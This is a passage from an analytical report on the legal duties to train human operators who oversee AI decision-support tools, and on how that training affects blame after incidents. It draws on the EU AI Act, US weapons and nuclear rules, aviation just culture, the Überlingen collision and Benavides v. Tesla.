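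- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or stop the system.

Article 14 is mainly a design requirement. The developer has to make it possible for people to understand the system, but the article does not require that anyone actually understand it. The developer can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, which could include training. Article 9, on risk management, covers training more directly. It requires developers to reduce risks by informing deployers and, "where appropriate", training them.

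Article 14 describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This plainly covers a controller who accepts a bad turn suggested by the adviser, but less clearly covers one who overlooks a conflict because the adviser did not mark it. Awareness of the bias is a low standard, since explaining it to Skitka's students did not reduce the number of events they missed.

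### Article 26: trained people with authority

The Act's clearest training duty is in Article 26, under which deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Authority and support matter as much as training. A hospital that trains nurses to question the sepsis score but disciplines them for ignoring an alert has not given them the authority to override it.

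The Act does not specify how much training is "necessary", how often to repeat it, how to test it or which staff count as overseers. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. They class the radiologists who read the scans as users, and the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who watch for a decline in accuracy. But they also describe a radiologist who corrects a single AI-generated report as carrying out real-time oversight. A hospital that adopted the first classification could train one senior radiologist to the standard of Article 26 and give everyone else only the weaker Article 4 measures. That would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 14, because an auditor who reviews cases the next day cannot override an output in time.

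The developer can settle the question in the instructions, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow them. If the instructions require every nurse who receives alerts to practise first with missed cases, the hospital has a legal duty to arrange that practice.

### Updates and substantial modification

The Act's main rule on updates requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change legally becomes the developer and must write the instructions. This could apply to a hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own patients, unless the developer had planned for local training.

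The rule triggers an assessment of the system but no training for its operators. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many permitted updates fall below the threshold but change how people should rely on the output. The update described earlier, which raised accuracy but changed where the errors occurred, would probably be one of them if the developer had planned the retraining and the purpose stayed the same.

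The Act may still indirectly require deployers to retrain staff. The instructions must be "correct", so the developer must revise them if the tool's limits change, and training on the old limits may then no longer be the "necessary" training under Article 26. This reading is reasonable, but a deployer has to infer it from two separate articles, and the Act sets no deadline for retraining.

The amended Act is more explicit when another organisation becomes the developer by substantially modifying a system. The original developer must then generally tell the new developer about "known limitations and failure modes". The Omnibus added this duty to the list of those that carry fines. Operators have no equivalent right to that information.

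### When the duties begin

Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may face no fine.

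Many tools will remain outside these rules for longer. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered by the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy a sepsis tool in early 2028 and use it for years without having to train its nurses under Article 26. The exemption also gives developers a reason to avoid significant design changes, including ones that would make the tool safer.

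### Why aviation follows its own rules

The Act applies to most of aviation indirectly, because lawmakers did not want to interfere with aviation's existing certification system and authorities. It exempts products under certain sectoral laws, including those for cars, trains and drones, from nearly all of its provisions. For aviation more widely, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take into account the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 when it writes detailed rules about AI safety components. EASA's draft specifications are part of this process.

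The Omnibus extended the arrangement to more parts of the aviation regulation, including provisions on air traffic controllers. But the arrangement covers only the requirements for the system itself, and these must be "taken into account", which is weaker than saying they "apply". It leaves out Article 26's duty to use trained people. The conflict adviser's training requirements will therefore have to come from aviation law and EASA's own provisions on training.

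The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the preamble excludes tools meant solely for user assistance or efficiency. A developer could therefore argue that the conflict adviser has no safety function because it is meant to fit in more traffic. The adviser would still count as a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangered people, but lawyers could dispute whether a missed conflict is a failure when the adviser is working as designed.

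Air traffic controllers already have a stronger safeguard in their licensing rules, Regulation 2015/340. If a change to their working environment calls for "conversion training", they must receive it before they work in the changed environment, whereas the AI Act does not require training to come first. The rule predates AI tools and does not specify what to teach about them.

### US weapons policy: Directive 3000.09

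The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, so its training duties do not cover air-defence crews. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version requires the armed services to establish training for operators and commanders and review it periodically. The training is meant to ensure that they understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, knowledge that Patriot crews lacked in 2003.

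Under the directive, changes made to a system after operational testing lead to new tests of whether its safety features still work, but updates to the training depend on the periodic review. A software update could therefore pass its tests and reach a crew before anyone had revised the course. The directive is also internal policy that the chain of command enforces, and no outside inspector can fine a unit for poor training.

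On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), to review it every year thereafter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The directive works partly by defining levels of autonomy, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes, so a revision could also change which weapons fall under each rule.

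A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" or limits operators' judgement over the use of force. Shorter testing would weaken training even if the training clauses stayed the same, because instructors learn most of a weapon's limits from its tests.

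### The US nuclear training rule

The US rule on training nuclear plant staff, 10 CFR 50.120, is stricter than either of the others about updating training when things change, though it is not about AI. In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to address the training of plant staff. The NRC first issued a policy statement that relied on the industry's own accreditation scheme. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the policy statement was not enough because the law called for binding requirements, and the NRC adopted the rule in 1993.

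Each plant's licence holder must train nine groups of staff, from shift supervisors to electricians, using a "systems approach to training". NRC regulations define this as five steps: analyse the job, derive learning objectives from it, design the training around them, test whether trainees have mastered them, and revise the training based on how trainees perform on the job. The licence holder must also update the programme when the plant or its procedures change, and keep records for NRC inspectors. Installing an AI tool to diagnose faults would be a change to the plant, so the licence holder would have to update the training to reflect it.

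The operators at the reactor controls hold personal licences under separate rules. They take an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle, which lasts up to two years. The requalification programme must also keep them informed of design changes. These requirements applied in 2025, but in May of that year the president ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations by November 2026, so the current rules may differ.

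| Rule | Who must act | Names the tool's limits | Links training to updates | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Developer and deployer, for their staff | No | No | National authorities, with penalties that vary |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developer, for the deployer and overseers | Yes | No, though instructions must cover planned changes | Fines, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
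| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer, for overseers | Only through the instructions | Only by implication | Fines, from the same dates |
| EU controller licensing rules | Training organisation, for controllers | No | Yes, before controllers work with the change | Controllers may not work in the changed environment until trained |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US armed services, for operators and commanders | Yes | Through periodic review | Chain of command |
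| 10 CFR 50.120 | Licence holder, for nine groups of plant staff | No | Yes | NRC inspections and penalties |

None of these rules combines an explicit duty to teach the tool's limits, a duty to retrain after updates, and an outside body that can enforce both. An air navigation service provider could come closest to this combination by teaching the content of Articles 13 and 14 in conversion training.

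### Certificates or competence

A common worry is that training duties produce certificates instead of competence. The AI Act partly supports this worry, since no article requires deployers to test whether operators can catch the tool's errors. A slide presentation and a list of signatures might satisfy Article 4. Patriot crews also passed their assessments before 2003, and doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT gave them bad advice.

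Paperwork can even do harm if it hides a bad design. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Certifying that a controller knows to check every proposal does not give the controller the 40 seconds each check takes. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter says "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Training certificates may reinforce that belief among managers.

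One argument for even a dull training duty is that it creates records. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording each training measure's type, content, length and participants, and checking regularly whether it worked. An inspector could use such records to discover that half the night shift trained on version 3 of a tool that is now on version 5, a mismatch that might otherwise go unnoticed until after an accident. But an entry such as "AI awareness, two hours, attended" would reveal little. A useful record shows the tool's version, the kinds of failure each person practised with and how many failures they caught.

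A legal duty can also let operators refuse work for which they have not been trained, as it does for controllers who need conversion training. The AI Act gives nurses weaker protection. Article 14 should let them disregard a particular score, and anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act, but neither lets nurses refuse a shift. Nurses who refused could cite Article 26 once it applies, but national employment law would determine whether they were protected from dismissal.

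There is little evidence on compliance, partly because the most important duties have not begun. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who helps deployers prepare for the high-risk rules says they repeatedly have the same gaps in their evidence and believe that compliance is "the vendor's job". The consultant gives no figures, and clients who seek help may not be typical. The European Union supports its change to Article 4 with data on the burden of compliance, but not on whether the original duty made anyone better at using AI.

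The nuclear rule requires plants to revise training according to how people perform at work, which suggests a way to make the duties more than paperwork. A hospital could do part of this under the AI Act by asking the developer to put a performance test in the instructions, such as recognising a set number of sepsis cases that the tool missed. Article 26 would then oblige the hospital to run the test. Developers may resist because a demanding test makes a tool harder to sell, which is also why Boeing resisted simulator training.

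## How training affects who is held responsible after an incident

Suppose two aircraft pass 2 miles apart because the conflict adviser missed the conflict and the controller did too. Investigators find that the controller passed a course on exactly this kind of miss four months earlier. The provider's lawyers could then argue that the controller is responsible:

1. The course taught the controller about the adviser's limit.
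2. A controller who knows about a limit can detect the errors it causes.
3. A controller who can detect an error, and has the authority to act, must answer for not acting.

SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) notes that liability now falls on the controller who decides what to do about a conflict. It adds that nobody has clearly divided responsibility among the controller, the provider and the developer of a digital assistant.

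"Answering for" a mistake can mean explaining it to investigators, facing discipline, paying compensation or going to prison. The argument gives investigators a good reason to ask for an explanation, but a prosecutor would need much more. Employers usually pay the compensation anyway, because most legal systems make them liable for harm that their staff negligently cause at work.

### Testing the argument

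Passing a course does not prove that the controller knew about the limit on the day of the incident. The controller may have forgotten it, or the training may have been out of date. Suppose the controller learned that version 3 of the adviser misses aircraft that level off unexpectedly, but the provider has since installed version 4, which catches those and misses climbing departures. The training record then shows only that the controller was taught about a weakness the adviser no longer has, and the outdated training may explain why the controller was watching the wrong aircraft.

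The weakest step is from knowing that an aid can fail to detecting when it does. Researchers have repeatedly found that people who know an aid can fail still overlook its failures. The controller may also lack time. If six proposals arrive within three minutes and each takes 40 seconds to check, checking them all takes four minutes, so even a perfectly trained controller has to leave some unchecked.

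People catch many errors, especially after practising with similar ones, so JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, is too sweeping when it calls the assumption that the person in the loop can intervene a "false premise". Simulator tests can show how often people catch a particular kind of error. If ten of twelve trained controllers caught it in realistic traffic, the controller who missed it in live traffic should explain why. If only four caught it, the provider has more to explain than the controller.

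A controller may also have the formal right to reject any proposal but little practical freedom to do so. A supervisor may demand a written reason for each rejection but none for an acceptance, which soon makes rejecting proposals a nuisance. Or the provider may have raised the traffic limit so far that nobody could manage the sector without accepting most of the adviser's proposals.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the controller shares responsibility. One person can become responsible without another becoming less so. The syllabus is also evidence of what the provider knew. If it includes a warning that the adviser misses climbing departures, a court may ask why the provider kept using the adviser where departures climb through other traffic.

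In some cases, training does justify holding the operator responsible. Suppose an AI adviser fails to flag a conflict between aircraft, and the controller misses it too while watching a film on a phone. The controller had practised handling this failure on the current version last month and had four minutes to act in light traffic. It would be hard to blame the adviser's developer for the controller's inattention, though the developer might still have to explain why the adviser missed the conflict.

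### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

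Training can increase the blame placed on an operator after an incident, because a certificate makes a failure of the whole system look like one person's lapse. In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator supervising the car was distracted by a phone. It also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for failing to guard against complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

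The usual reply is that professionals must keep some responsibility, and there are good reasons for this. A controller who would never have to answer for a bad turn has less reason to check the adviser's proposals. Passengers and patients also need someone who can explain a decision and has a duty to do so. Controllers want the final say. IFATCA's policy is that AI should only support controllers' decisions and never replace them, and it would be odd for controllers to insist on making the decision but accept no responsibility for it.

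This reply does not refute Elish, whose concern is that operators are blamed out of proportion to their control. The Uber operator could have put the phone away, but could not rewrite the software or bring back the second crew member. It seems fair to hold the operator responsible for the phone and the company for the rest, but the criminal case dealt only with the operator.

### Blamed for following, blamed for rejecting

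Operators may be blamed whether they follow a tool's advice or ignore it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan (2024) imagines one pilot who has an accident after ignoring an AI's advice and another who has one after following unsafe advice. It would be easy to blame either pilot, which Kirwan calls a "double bind". The table applies this to the conflict adviser and adds the cases in which the controller chose correctly but something still went wrong.

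| Advice and response | Likely accusation after an incident | Training record that helps the controller | Training record that hurts the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | "You stopped thinking for yourself," for example after a pilot turned the wrong way and the controller noticed late | The controller practised monitoring the turn and did so reliably | An instructor had noted that the controller looks away once a proposal is accepted |
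| Right, rejected | "You ignored a tool that would have prevented this" | The course taught controllers to reject such proposals near storms, and there was a storm | The controller had repeatedly rejected good proposals in the simulator, and had feedback on it |
| Wrong, followed | "You knew it could be wrong" | The course covered an older version, or left this failure out | The controller caught the same failure on the same version last month |
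| Wrong, rejected | "Your own solution was worse" | The controller's solution followed the method taught | The course taught a safer alternative that the controller did not try |

A record with only the entry "adviser course, passed" would probably hurt the controller more than it helped, because it suggests that the controller knew the adviser's limits but doesn't show which limits the course covered.

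Investigators first have to find out whether the advice was right, and Kirwan warns that they may not be able to tell from the data because advanced AI is so complex and opaque. The provider can help by logging what the adviser received and displayed. If the developer has also kept the version in use at the time, investigators could rerun the logged traffic through it.

The table leaves out the adviser's misses, where there is no advice to follow or reject, and tools that are switched off. In an early study that Kirwan describes, tower controllers thought a digital assistant would be most useful when they were very busy. If they switched it on only then and an accident happened in quiet traffic, someone would ask whether the assistant could have helped. A provider that makes a tool optional should therefore teach controllers when it expects them to use the tool, and put the same rule in the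 operations manual.

Fear of blame can also change how people use a tool. Kirwan expects that worried professionals may avoid it, or agree with it whenever the situation is unclear. They may also report less openly, because a sentence such as "I considered the AI's advice but trusted my own experience" could look bad in court. The provider would then lose reports that show where the tool goes wrong, which would make the next training course worse.

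One remedy is a written promise not to discipline controllers who made the checks they were taught, whether they accepted or rejected the proposal. The promise would not bind a court, and it would do harm if controllers could not make those checks in busy traffic. But it would stop managers from judging a decision solely by its outcome.

### IFATCA's proportional rule

IFATCA's policy is that an air traffic controller's responsibility "shall be proportionally decreased" according to the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene and control the system. Under related policies, controllers are not responsible when an automated system's "resolution advisory" leads to a loss of separation, or when they had no way to verify inaccurate data. IFATCA also argues that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled.

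IFATCA recognises that these policies are not law and that each state's legal system will decide who is liable. It also sees a gap in the policies. If a controller rejects optional advice, firmly believing it is wrong, and two aircraft then lose separation, the federation assumes the controller will "most certainly" bear the liability.

International procedures already contain a similar rule for airborne collision-avoidance systems. When a pilot follows the system's instruction to climb or descend, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again once the aircraft is back on its clearance or the crew has acknowledged a new one from the controller. The rule works because the pilot reports the manoeuvre and everyone knows who is in charge. There is no such handover with the conflict adviser,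 since the controller remains in charge throughout.

A practical objection to the proportional rule is that a more automated system can leave its operator better able to intervene. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a tower assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft use a runway and puts the new order into effect if the controller does nothing for a short time. It is more automated than the conflict adviser, which only makes suggestions, but a controller with time to look at the list can easily veto a change. A controller who receives six suggestions from the adviser in three minutes may be unable to check them all. Ability to intervene is the better guide, and the level of automation matters mainly because it affects that ability.

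"Proportionally" also implies more precision than anyone can deliver. A civil court can divide damages by percentage, but a criminal court cannot find a controller 40% guilty. The policy does not say who takes on the responsibility that the controller no longer bears. If the developer says the tool only gave advice and the provider says it bought an approved product, the people harmed may find that nobody accepts responsibility.

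Under IFATCA's policy, good training should increase a controller's responsibility because it improves the controller's ability to intervene. That would be fair if the improvement were real, so the federation has good reason to demand proof that a course improves performance, as well as more hours of training.

### Just culture and gross negligence

European aviation law already ties blame to training. Regulation 376/2014, which governs the reporting of safety incidents, defines just culture as one in which people are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". The definition does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

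Under the regulation, staff lose this protection only for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a "profound failure of professional responsibility" to take care that was evidently necessary. In the second case, the conduct must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised aviation safety. Otherwise, employers may not penalise staff on the basis of incident reports. Governments also may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learned about only through mandatory or voluntary reports, but this rule does not override national criminal law. A controller can therefore still be prosecuted even with the full support of an employer's just culture policy.

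Training can make a risk "obvious" that was not obvious before. If a course has shown a controller ten climbing departures that the adviser missed, the controller can hardly say that the eleventh was unforeseeable. However, overlooking a risk is different from disregarding it. A controller who misses an unmarked pair of aircraft during a run of radio calls has made an honest mistake, even after excellent training, but one who decides to stop scanning because the adviser is usually right comes much closer to gross negligence.

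Baumgartner and Malakis think AI makes it necessary to consider redrawing the line between negligence and honest mistakes. They ask who is to blame if a controller receives a strange suggestion from a neural network and something goes wrong. They argue that the organisation has a duty to train controllers in such systems, since controllers have no formal training in them. If controllers are poorly trained, it will be hard to blame them, because their actions will be in line with their training.

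This is a good defence for today's controllers, but it would weaken as soon as providers started running courses. A provider could run a cheap course to remove it. Baumgartner and Malakis do not propose new wording, and the existing wording may be flexible enough, but investigators have no agreed way to apply it to AI. They could ask whether the controller had practised with this failure on this version, how much time the controller had, and how often similarly trained colleagues catch the failure.

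Just culture should also cover the people who build, test and deploy the tool. Kirwan wonders whether terms such as "wilful violation" could apply to an AI, since they imply intent. They can certainly apply to a manager who switches the adviser on after reading test results showing that more training is needed. The regulation protects "front-line operators or other persons", and Baumgartner and Malakis point out that engineers, testers and safety staff can also be negligent. An engineer who reports an honest error in the threshold deserves the same protection as a controller who reports a missed conflict.

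### The developer's duty to warn and the deployer's duty to train

Outside aviation's reporting rules, ordinary liability law gives developers and deployers different duties. A developer generally has to warn users about dangers it knows or should know about and explain how to use the product safely. A deployer, as an employer, has to take reasonable care that its staff can do their jobs, which includes training them. If the developer's instructions warn that the adviser is unreliable while a military area is active, and the provider never tells its controllers, the provider is much more likely to be held liable than the developer. If the developer left the warning out, the provider may not have known there was a limit to teach.

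In many US states, the maker of a prescription medical device fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then has to decide what to tell the patient. A developer of a diagnostic tool therefore has a legal reason to list every known limit, even if the list becomes too long to be useful. A hospital that turns the list into a course on the five limits that matter most reduces the danger to patients, but it has to be able to defend its choice.

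The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products, expressly including software and AI, that are placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes developers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the directive's provisions are relevant to training and updates.

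| Subject | What the directive says | Example for the conflict adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Courts consider a product's presentation and instructions when judging whether it is defective | The manual fails to say that an unmarked pair may be in conflict |
| Learning | Courts consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release | The adviser adapts to a sector's traffic and stops marking a rare kind of conflict |
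| Updates supplied | The developer is liable for defects introduced by updates under its control | Version 4 misses climbing departures that version 3 caught |
| Updates withheld | The developer is liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe | The developer has found a dangerous kind of miss but does not release the correction |

An old version is not defective just because a better one exists. The directive also gives special weight to failures of products meant to prevent damage, which would make it hard to defend a safety tool by saying that every tool misses something.

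The rule on shared fault may matter most to operators. If a defect and a third party's mistake together injure someone, the mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. A developer could not cut an injured passenger's compensation by proving that the controller had passed the course and should have noticed the problem. It could still use the training record to seek a contribution from the provider under national law.

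Training operators before installing an update can conflict with installing it promptly. The directive's preamble says a developer should not be liable for a missing update if the owner failed to install it. If the developer offers a safety correction and the provider waits five weeks for all its controllers to finish simulator sessions, the provider takes on some of the risk of an accident in those weeks. Waiting may still be right if an unannounced change would be more dangerous. The provider should record its comparison of the two risks and, if the fault is serious, restrict use of the adviser in the meantime.

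The directive does not create a general duty to train. Someone who wants compensation from a provider for poor training usually has to prove fault under national negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. Victims will therefore often find it easier to claim against the developer for bad instructions than against the provider for a bad course.

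### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that locates nearby aircraft through their transponders and coordinates its instructions with their systems. TCAS is conventional automation, but users of any decision-support tool can face the problem central to this accident, which is whom to obey when a person and a machine disagree.

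Rodríguez Fernández (2015), in *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*, uses Spanish court findings to reconstruct the last moments before a Boeing and a Russian Tupolev collided. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, ordered the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. At about the same time, the Swiss controller told the Tupolev to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.

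The German investigators listed the Tupolev crew's descent as an immediate cause, alongside the controller's late instruction. On the simple argument from training, the crew were responsible because they heard the order from TCAS and could have obeyed it. But the investigators also found that aviation had introduced TCAS in a way that did not fully match the system's philosophy, and that the rules on it from international bodies, national authorities, the manufacturer and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory.

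MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, citing the investigation report, reports that one part of the crew's manual gave priority to the controller, while another, three sub-chapters later, forbade manoeuvres against TCAS orders. It also reports that the manufacturer's pilot guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. Even if the crew had mastered a course based on these documents, they would have learned contradictory instructions.

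The controller was in a similar position. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, which managers had tolerated at night for years. He did not know that maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen, and he could not see the instructions TCAS was giving the crews. In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him.

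In 2007 a Swiss court tried eight other employees of Skyguide, the company that controlled the airspace. *B752/T154 Skyguide Uberlingen Germany 2002 legal process air traffic controller ATC* records that the court convicted three managers and the leader of the maintenance project and acquitted the other four. The managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the project leader received a suspended fine of 13,500 Swiss francs. The court acquitted the four partly because having one controller on duty was common practice in light traffic. It also found no proof that the controller had lacked the information needed for the job.

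Courts elsewhere have treated front-line staff more harshly. In 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after a trainee controller confused their flight numbers and one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS. About 100 people were injured when that crew took last-second evasive action. In 2010 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of both the supervising controller and the trainee, whose on-the-job training was evidently not a sufficient excuse.

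In 2006 a court in Constance held the German state responsible for the Überlingen collision because it had never validly transferred control of the airspace to Skyguide, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). Victims' relatives also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the makers of TCAS, in Barcelona. They alleged three defects, and the Spanish courts disagreed about two of them.

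| Alleged defect in TCAS | Trial court, 2010 | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not reverse its orders when both aircraft descended | Not proved | Proved | Proved |
| The makers knew of a fault in its software and did not correct it | Not proved | Proved | Makers not liable, because they had to follow the design approved by US regulators |
| The pilot's manual did not clearly say to obey TCAS over the controller | Proved | Proved | Proved |

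The manual was the only defect that all three courts accepted. The makers' best defence was that regulators had approved the design, which protected them from liability for the software but not for the manual. Developers of AI tools have good reason to state clearly what an operator should do when the tool and a colleague disagree, because such a statement costs far less than a new algorithm.

After the accident, ICAO and national authorities gave TCAS orders priority over controllers' instructions, according to Airbus' *Safety Innovation #11* (2023). Instructors could then teach one rule and let crews practise it. A crew that followed a controller against TCAS today would have a much weaker defence than the Tupolev's crew, and clear training would arguably have increased its responsibility.

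### Benavides v. Tesla, 2025

The other case concerns a private driver who had no employer to train him. In April 2019 he was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road and taking the car to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

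*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a pretrial order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what Tesla had told the driver. The manual on the car's touchscreen said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". The car also displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel each time he switched Autosteer on. But Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for, like the one he was on, and had advertised a car that was "driving itself".

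The driver testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he remained responsible for it, but he also said he expected it to stop for a parked car. He would have passed a test that asked only who was responsible for the car. This is a problem for any attempt to infer responsibility from training, because operators can sincerely accept that they are responsible for a tool and still be wrong about what it will do.

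Tesla also had evidence that its warnings were not working. In three months, Autopilot had locked the driver out 23 times for inattention. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not give him more training or seriously restrict his use of the system. An air navigation service provider could face the same criticism if it logs a controller accepting every proposal within a second and does nothing.

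Tesla argued that the danger of not watching the road was obvious and that it had given extensive warnings. Stempel (2025) reported that the judge let the claim of inadequate warnings go to trial, partly because Autopilot's risks might be hard to find in the touchscreen manual. Under Florida law, people who never read a warning usually cannot blame its wording, but they may have a case if the manufacturer made it hard to read. A deployer that puts a tool's limits on page 90 of an online course should not assume that publishing them was enough.

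In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The driver had settled with the victims separately. Under the EU's new directive, a developer found liable for a defect in a comparable case could not have used the driver's fault to cut the compensation it owed the victims to a third. However, EU law does not itself provide for punitive damages.

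In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. It also says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). Applying that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) lists the appeal as pending and records a brief that a business coalition filed in support of Tesla that month.

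The claim that Tesla should have trained the driver better was less successful than the claim about warnings. An expert for the victims wanted to testify that Tesla's training for new owners was inadequate and had increased the risk of the crash. The District Court excluded that opinion because the expert had not said what the training left out, what Tesla should have taught instead, or what standard the training should have met. The expert also had not explained why more training would have made the crash less likely. A controller who blamed an accident on poor training could face the same objections. Naming the missing exercise and the version of the adviser it should have covered would help, as would showing that controllers who did the exercise caught the failure more often.
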